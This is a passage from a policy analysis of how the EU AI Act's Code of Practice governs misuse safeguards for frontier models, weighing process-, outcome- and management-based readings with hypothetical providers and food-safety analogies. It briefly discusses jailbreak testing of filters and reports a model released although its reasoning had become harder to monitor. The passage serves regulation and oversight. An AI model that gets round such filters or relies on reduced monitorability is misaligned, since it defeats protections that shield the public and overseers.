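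The main counterargument is that Article 55(1)(b) expressly includes risks that stem from a model's "development". Recital 97, quoted in *Deep dive into the AI Act* (2024), also qualifies the exclusion, because the company must still comply with the Act when it places the model on the market after its research. On this view, a company that releases a model must account for the risks that arose during its development. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

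That argument works well for a model that later goes on sale, but not for one that never leaves the laboratory. It is also unnecessary for a model already on the market when the company tested it, because the exclusion covers only activities before release. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reports that one of the two OpenAI models involved in the Hugging Face attack was Sol, the company's flagship, so Sol's release date could matter a great deal.

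The dispute matters less for misuse safeguards. Members of the public can't jailbreak a model they have no access to, and once a provider offers them access, the model is on the market. The exclusion would still leave gaps, since an employee could misuse an unreleased model, or a thief could copy it before the provider added any filters. And if the Office learned of a reckless test shortly before a launch, the provider could argue that the Act did not yet apply. The same argument would undermine an order to keep the model off the market.

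### A small office

The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff in July 2026, according to Stan. In late September, the New York Times reported that the AI safety unit had about 40 staff and that staffing and budget constraints had hampered enforcement, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026). Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament and an ally of the Commission's president, said enforcement was "not on the level" he would like.

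According to Mätzler, the Office has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing and opened channels for whistleblowers, complaints and reports from companies that build on the models. An engineer could, for example, report a failed filter that the Office might otherwise take weeks to find. Under Article 89, companies that build on the models can also lodge formal complaints if they believe a provider has broken the rules.

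In an open letter that Uuk describes, three civil society groups (The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain) point out that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. They ask the EU to build the capacity to verify those claims, including evaluation results, and urge the Commission to be ready to use all its powers, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market. Two members of the European Parliament and the computer scientist Stuart Russell joined the appeal.

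Breaking a misuse safeguard may take the AI Office less work than judging the risk this reveals. The UK AI Security Institute's experts broke one well-defended system in about seven hours, and even a small team can spare that much time. But a jailbreak alone does not show that a risk is unacceptable. The Office would also have to work out how much the answers help a would-be attacker, how many people would try, and whether the provider's estimate of the resulting harm is credible. It would have to do this for several companies that each release new models a few times a year. With about 40 people, it can examine a few of these cases thoroughly and will have to rely on the providers' own assessments for much of the rest.

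## Whether the standard is process-based or outcome-based

The AI Office relies on providers' own assessments, and how much this matters depends on what kind of rule the Code is. If a provider complies by taking prescribed steps, an official mainly has to check that it took them. If compliance depends on what the safeguards achieve, the official has to find out how well they work. If the rule is management-based, the official has to judge whether the provider's plan and reasons are good enough. The European Commission's text gives each reading some support.

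### The argument that it is process-based

This argument has three premises:

1. Providers write the criteria by which they judge their own safeguards.
2. No provision states how well a safeguard must perform.
3. Most of the duties are to assess, document and justify.

If these premises are enough to show that the standard is process-based, a provider complies by doing the required work and documenting it, even if its safeguards turn out to be poor.

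Providers write their own criteria but must also justify them, so a provider can follow its criteria and still be in breach.

The Code also sets no performance figure for safeguards, but a rule can require a result without giving a number. Suppose the law says that a landlord must keep a flat fit to live in, but no statute gives a minimum temperature. A tenant with no heating in January still has a good case, and the landlord can't defend himself by showing that he inspected the boiler every month. The lack of a number makes a breach harder to prove, but the landlord must still provide a habitable flat.

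Only two of the ten Commitments, those on safety and security mitigations, are mainly about putting protections in place. The rest concern planning, analysis, decisions, reporting and organisation. This count is a poor guide to the weight of each duty, though, since Measure 4.2 is only a few lines long and can keep a model off the market.

### The argument that it is outcome-based

The opposing argument also has three premises:

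1. Measure 4.2 bars a release unless the systemic risks are acceptable.
2. Measure 5.1 requires safeguards to be sufficiently robust under attack.
3. Recital (i) requires signatories to read every Measure in light of the objective of assessing and mitigating systemic risks.

On this view, the steps exist for the sake of the result, and a provider with failing safeguards can't defend itself with its paperwork.

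Measure 4.2 requires only that the risks be "determined to be acceptable", and the provider makes that determination. A provider that honestly but mistakenly judged the risks acceptable would therefore satisfy the wording. Commitment 5 comes closer to requiring an outcome, since its purpose is to ensure that the risks "are acceptable", but it refers back to Commitment 4 and so to the provider's determination.

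The robustness requirement doesn't set a separate outcome either. Mitigations must be "sufficiently" robust, and the most plausible test of that is whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Any doubt about who decides what risk is acceptable therefore also applies to whether mitigations are robust enough.

Recital (i) helps rule out readings that would make a Measure pointless. But its stated objective, "to assess and mitigate", describes activities without setting a level of safety.

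Treating risk as an outcome is also a problem because nobody can observe risk. Officials can count attacks and measure how many jailbreaks succeed, but they can't see whether the chance of an attack last year was one in ten or one in ten thousand. Nor can they infer it from the harm that followed a release, since disaster may follow a careful release and not a reckless one. Even an official who cares only about results therefore has to judge an estimate, and its reliability depends on the testing and reasoning behind it.

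Most of the Code reads like a set of management-based rules. In a presentation on rule design, the legal scholar Cary Coglianese gives "Establish and execute a safety management program" as an example of such a rule, and "Avoid a transportation accident" as an example of a rule that requires the final outcome.

### The argument that it is management-based

Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, distinguish the three kinds of rule by whether the government intervenes at the stage of the firm's planning, its actions or its output. Management-based rules apply to the planning, and many also require the firm to carry out its plan.

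The argument that the Code belongs in this group is as follows:

1. The provider chooses the safeguards.
2. The law sets the goal of mitigating systemic risk.
3. The regulator can review the provider's reasoning and reject it.

A provider can combine safeguards as it likes if the result is appropriate, though its choice is limited because recital (a) often calls for at least the state of the art.

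A more troubling problem is that the law sets only part of the goal. It tells providers to mitigate the risk but leaves them to propose how much risk may remain. In Coglianese and Lazer's account, a government needs only a general understanding of its objective, which it may be unable to measure well. "Fewer people should get help with building a weapon" meets that requirement but is too general to settle a dispute between a 5% limit and a 10% limit.

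The third premise may not hold in practice. The AI Office may review a provider's reasoning, but a model can go on sale before that review happens. If nobody reads the plans, a management-based rule can become a paperwork exercise. Some regulators guard against this by approving plans in advance. Coglianese and Lazer report that Canada did so for fish processors' safety plans, while the United States checked such plans afterwards. This objection is serious, but it concerns enforcement more than the meaning of the Code.

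The management-based reading fits the Code's text best. It explains why the Code requires so much analysis and why complete documentation doesn't guarantee compliance. The National Academies' *Summary Assessment*, the closing chapter of a 2018 report on safety rules for hazardous industries, explains that management-based rules require firms to take actions meant to improve an outcome, without requiring them to achieve a specific one. People often confuse these rules with outcome-based rules and call them "performance-based" because both kinds leave firms free to choose their methods.

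### Three providers

Three hypothetical providers show where the readings lead to different verdicts. Each provider has a model that is strong in biology and relies mainly on a filter to prevent misuse.

| Provider | Process-based rule | Outcome-based rule | The Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests carelessly, but nobody ever breaks the filter | Breach | No breach | Breach |
| Tests carefully, but has very loose criteria | No breach | Breach if the risk is too high | Breach if its reasons don't hold up |
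| Misses its own criteria and releases anyway | Breach if following the criteria is a required step | Breach if the risk is too high | Breach |

**Careless testing.** Two employees spend an afternoon trying last year's jailbreaks on the filter. Every jailbreak fails, and the company releases the model. A year later, there is still no known bypass.

The company has breached Measure 3.2 and Appendix 3, because its release decision depends almost entirely on a filter that it barely tested. The company also needed an outside evaluator, unless an exception applied. It probably breached Measure 4.1 as well, because such weak evidence requires a very wide safety margin. Article 55(1)(a) of the Act also requires state-of-the-art evaluation, so the company would still have that duty if it left the Code.

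Suppose a company releases a model without good reason to think its misuse filter works, and a year passes with no known misuse. The company may not have breached Measure 5.1, because the filter may be excellent. It is still at fault under the Code, but it would not be under a purely outcome-based rule, so the Code can't be purely outcome-based. The year without known misuse is also weaker evidence than it looks, since a criminal who found a bypass would probably keep quiet.

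Another company sets loose criteria. It hires skilled attackers for several months and reports every result. Eight percent of the attackers get through, or 40% after the company applies a fivefold safety margin, and its Framework allows 50%. The company estimates that 200 people a year will seriously seek help with a weapon and that each person who gets help has a one-in-a-thousand chance of carrying out an attack, so its limit permits an average of one attack every ten years. The company justifies the limit by pointing out that a competitor has a similar one.

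This company has not met its duty under Measure 4.1 to justify its criteria, because a competitor's limit doesn't show that the risk is acceptable. If the limit is indefensible, the filter also falls short of Measure 5.1, because it leaves too much risk. The company would comply if the Code were purely process-based, since it tested, documented, applied its criteria and gave a reason.

The verdict would be less certain if the company had chosen a stricter limit and defended it well. The AI Office might still consider the remaining risk too high, but it would need solid grounds to act. This is the most difficult kind of case for a management-based rule, because the provider has done everything well except choose how much risk other people must bear.

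**Ignored criteria.** The last company sets a limit of 5%, but its tests give 10% with the safety margin included. It releases the model anyway because a competitor is about to launch, and it admits all this in its Model Report.

A provider that proceeds with a model when its own figures show unacceptable risk breaches Measure 4.2, whether or not anyone misuses the model. The provider also can't give the justification that Measure 7.2 requires, because those figures contradict any claim that the risk is acceptable. Reporting the figures honestly doesn't cure either breach.

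This verdict fits all three readings to some extent, so it doesn't show which one is right. But it does distinguish the Code from a law that requires only planning. Coglianese and Lazer describe one such law in Massachusetts, which required factories to draw up plans for using less of certain toxic chemicals but didn't require them to carry out the plans.

The last company might raise its limit to 12% the day before the launch so that its model passes. Measure 1.3 lets providers update their Frameworks, so CSET (2025) is too optimistic in writing that predefined criteria ensure that providers cannot flexibly adjust their risk tolerance ahead of a release. But the company would have to record the change and its reasons, and the model's failure to meet the old limit is a poor reason. The company would then be in much the same position as the one with loose criteria.

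### When management-based rules work

Coglianese and Lazer find the case for management-based rules strongest when both the results are hard for the regulator to measure and firms differ too much, or change too quickly, for one set of instructions to suit them all.

Providers of frontier models meet the second condition mainly because their models change quickly, so a rule written for one year's filters may not suit the next year's models. Variety among providers matters less, since there are few of them and their products differ less than those of a pizza factory and a slaughterhouse.

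The condition on measurement is only half met, because testers can measure how often a filter fails against a given set of jailbreaks, but nobody can measure the yearly risk of a biological attack. Coglianese and Crum (2025) argue in *Leashes, not guardrails* that uniform performance tests suit general-purpose models badly because people use them for so many things. But they accept that a regulator could add a specific rule for a well-defined danger, such as requiring a chatbot to refer people to a crisis hotline when they ask how to harm themselves. Requests for help with known pathogens are closer to that example than to the whole range of things a model can do, so the case against performance standards is weaker for misuse safeguards than for general-purpose AI as a whole.

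A firm's incentives matter too. In Coglianese and Lazer's model, the firm weighs the cost of planning, the expected gain from carrying out the plan, and the penalties for doing neither. Where planning reveals ways to save money, a duty to plan may be enough to get the firm to act. In one Massachusetts survey, about 80% of factories carried out at least some of the projects they had identified, though the law did not require them to.

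In the food industry, by contrast, investigators often can't trace contaminated meat to a particular plant, so the plant bears only part of the losses its mistakes cause. US food safety rules therefore require firms both to make plans and to follow them. AI providers are in a similar position, because strong filters use computing power and annoy customers, while most of the harm from an attack would fall on other people. Providers therefore need pressure both to analyse the risk honestly and to act on what they find, which is why Measure 4.2's requirement to stop is so important.

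Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, has some of the best evidence that management-based rules can work. Using data on just over 31,000 US manufacturing plants, she compared plants in 14 states that had adopted such rules for toxic chemicals with plants elsewhere. Plants under the rules cut their total releases more and were more likely to reduce pollution at its source.

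The early evidence on food was encouraging but weaker. According to Coglianese and Lazer, Salmonella in US meat fell by roughly 10% to 60%, depending on the product, after the new rules took effect. These before-and-after comparisons don't control for other causes. Coglianese and Crum cite a 2017 study that also found a drop in foodborne illness, but they warn that good results are never guaranteed. In 2018, the National Academies found that systematic research was still lacking on which types of rule work and when.

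These results only partly apply to AI. Factories release chemicals every day, so a researcher can see whether a rule reduces the total. An attack with a biological weapon may never happen, with or without the Code, so ten years without one would be weak evidence that the Code had worked.

In 2000 and 2001, the US Department of Agriculture examined 47 meat and poultry plants in depth and found significant violations at 44, mostly because the plants had not analysed their hazards completely. The department had inspectors at every plant, but they lacked the training to judge whether a plant's safety plan was well designed. Its two largest inspection offices expected to need up to five more years to review all the plans.

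The AI Office has far fewer companies to supervise, which should make proper reviews possible. But its staff need to understand weapons and jailbreaks and work fast, because a review that takes a year may end after the provider has replaced the model.

Penalties also have to be large enough to deter violations. In a 2025 AI Frontiers article, Henry Papadatos doubted that fines of up to 3% of turnover would deter companies that already spend far more than they earn. An order to withdraw a model from the EU market would probably worry them more.

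### Why security has a list and misuse does not

The Code treats protection against theft differently. Commitment 6 requires a provider to name the threat actors its defences are meant to stop, and Appendix 4 lists security measures with the objective of each. A provider may replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective, but must justify the substitute in the Model Report.

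Misuse safeguards could have had a similar list. The right-hand column of the table is invented.

| Objective in Appendix 4 | Listed security measure | Possible counterpart for misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Prevent unauthorised network access | Multi-factor authentication and strong passwords, among others | Identity checks before detailed help with dangerous subjects |
| Reduce the risk of parameters leaking through software interfaces | Limits on the rate of output | Limits on how often an account can retry blocked requests |
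| Detect suspicious activity | Detection tools on all networks and devices | Monitoring of accounts for repeated attempts at misuse |
| Respond to malicious activity in time | A security team that handles alerts and breaches | A team that confirms and fixes reported jailbreaks within a set time |

Because Appendix 4 lists multi-factor authentication, an official can ask a provider that lacks it what replaces it. But if a provider doesn't limit repeated attempts to jailbreak its model, the official first has to argue that an appropriate set of safeguards would include such a limit.

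Commitment 6 prescribes measures but lets providers substitute others that meet its objectives, within a plan that the provider still has to write. Even this commitment isn't strictly outcome-based. It doesn't state what share of break-ins a defence must stop, and a provider could implement every listed measure badly.

The Code doesn't explain the difference. One likely reason for it is that companies have protected computer networks for decades and largely agree on the basics, but have no comparable agreement on how to stop jailbreaks. Recital (f) slightly weakens this explanation, because it describes finding the most effective methods as an evolving challenge for both safety and security.

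How providers release models probably matters more. Commitment 6 stops applying once a model's parameters are public, so its list only has to cover models the company still controls. Measure 5.1 also covers downloadable models, for which half of the hypothetical list would be useless. Theft is also a simpler event than a jailbreak, because someone has either copied the parameters or not, while a jailbreak may produce anything from a textbook paragraph to a working protocol.

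These reasons justify leaving out a single list of filters for every model, but not leaving out all defaults. A provider that hosts its own model can surely run a team that fixes jailbreaks, and the Code could require one unless the provider has something equally good. These reasons also don't explain why providers must say which attackers they are guarding against for theft but not for misuse. If Measure 5.1 required this for misuse, an official could at least ask whether a filter stops the people it is supposed to stop.

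### What critics and defenders get right

In her November 2026 article for Tech Policy Press, Martino Lena argues that providers make value judgements that look like technical details. When OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra's capabilities, it counted refusals as successes, assuming the model could have done what it declined to do. This was a cautious choice to risk overestimating the model's capabilities rather than underestimating them, but OpenAI did not distinguish it from an ordinary method in its system card.

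Her second example is that OpenAI released Astra although the model's reasoning had become harder to monitor, and treated its underlying alignment as the main safeguard. In the third, Anthropic did not give the UK AI Security Institute access to Mythos 5.1 before release, and a few days later its chief executive committed the company to embedding outside evaluators. Martino Lena accepts that all these decisions may be defensible, but she objects that a general duty to disclose acceptance criteria covers none of them.

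She proposes that the next revision of the Code include a public taxonomy, owned by the regulator, of the points in a model's life where such judgements are unavoidable. The taxonomy could follow the Code's stages, from identifying risks to monitoring after release. Providers would say what they decided at each point and on what principle. The AI Office could then compare their answers and see which companies are regularly outliers.

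This would make the company that tolerates one attack every ten years stand out beside companies with stricter limits. It would also keep the Code management-based and make the reasoning easier to review. But a provider could fill in every entry with a plausible sentence, and if all providers were equally lenient, none would stand out. The AI Office would still have to decide when a well-explained choice is wrong.

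Supporters of the Code compare it with what companies were doing before. CSET describes it as a minimum standard far above industry practice in July 2025. According to the assessments it cites, companies had almost never defined what level of risk was acceptable, and fewer than half of the firms in one review reported substantive testing for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale risks such as biological or cyber terrorism. Papadatos also sees the Code as a minimum that later rules can build on.

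A company that has to choose a limit, test against it and defend it is easier to hold to account than one with no limit at all. But the Code guarantees only a minimum of analysis and justification, so the level of safety can still vary between providers. CSET regrets how little providers have to publish, which leaves the public unable to see that variation.

Companies, by contrast, complain about legal uncertainty. Meta refused to sign partly for this reason, and Papadatos mentions a letter in which 46 chief executives asked for a two-year pause in the rules for general-purpose models. The uncertainty is real, because a provider can take every step in the Code and later learn that the Office considers its filter inadequate. Coglianese and Lazer saw the same difficulty in rules that require "appropriate" procedures, because neither the firm nor the inspector may know what counts as appropriate.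 Inspectors may then enforce the rule arbitrarily or side too readily with the firms they supervise.

The drafters could have given providers more certainty, as they did in Measure 8.1, on responsibilities within the company. That measure is "presumed to be fulfilled" if a signatory adopts a listed set of arrangements, but Measure 5.1 has no such presumption. A safe harbour of that kind would be risky for misuse, because a provider could keep relying on the list after attackers had learned to defeat everything on it. A numerical limit would also reduce the uncertainty, but companies that want clearer rules may not want a limit of that kind.

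Non-binding guidance can add detail to vague rules without making them rigid. Coglianese and Lazer describe how the US food regulator sets general duties in binding rules and publishes more detailed advice on plans it would probably accept. Firms may use other methods if they can show that those methods are adequate. Coglianese and Lazer also warn that everyone may come to treat the advice as binding.

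### How testing could move the standard towards outcomes

The same food safety rules show how a management-based system can include an outcome standard. Meat plants wrote and followed their own safety plans, but the US Department of Agriculture also set limits for Salmonella and tested samples. If a plant with an excellent plan still produced contaminated meat, the tests would show it. The department didn't rely on testing alone, because it could take only a limited number of samples and some meat had to be shipped before the results arrived.

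The AI Office could do something similar without amending the Code. Suppose it assembles a secret set of jailbreaks, renews it regularly and runs it against six comparable biology models. Five let through between 1% and 3% of the attacks and the sixth lets through 20%, but no provision of the Code defines 20% as too high.

The result would still have legal consequences. Measure 2.1 requires signatories to take account of relevant information from the AI Office when they identify risks, and Measure 4.1 requires them to consider what they learn from that process when they decide whether the risks are acceptable. Under Measure 7.6, a provider must update its Model Report if developments suggest that its earlier assessment was materially inaccurate. If the sixth provider had claimed a failure rate of 2%, the Office's test would be such a development. The provider would have to repeat its assessment,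 and then improve the filter, restrict the model or explain why the remaining risk was acceptable.

A benchmark that providers developed themselves could have a similar effect. Appendix 3.3 requires at least state-of-the-art techniques for testing safeguards. Once a shared set of attacks was clearly among the best ways to test them, a provider that did not use it would need an alternative at least as good. As results accumulated, officials and companies would learn what a good filter can achieve. The market leaders' results would then become an informal pass mark, because a provider whose filter performed far worse would struggle to call it appropriate.

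Such a mark would have to be specific to a type of attacker and a way of offering the model, which is what GovAI's proposed safeguard levels are meant to allow. It would also need frequent revision, since a company can train its filter on any attack it has seen. It would measure only how often attacks succeed, which is one part of the risk. The National Academies similarly note that data on near misses in hazardous industries may not track the risk of a major accident closely enough to support binding limits, but that regulators can still use them to see whether their rules are having an effect.

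In 2001, a US appeals court held that the Salmonella limits exceeded the department's powers, because they partly measured contamination already in the meat when it reached the plant. A provider that the Commission fined for missing an informal pass mark could similarly object that the Act requires it to mitigate systemic risks but does not set a success rate. The Commission would have a stronger case if it used the test result as evidence that the provider had underestimated the risk, and then showed how much harm the successful attacks could do.
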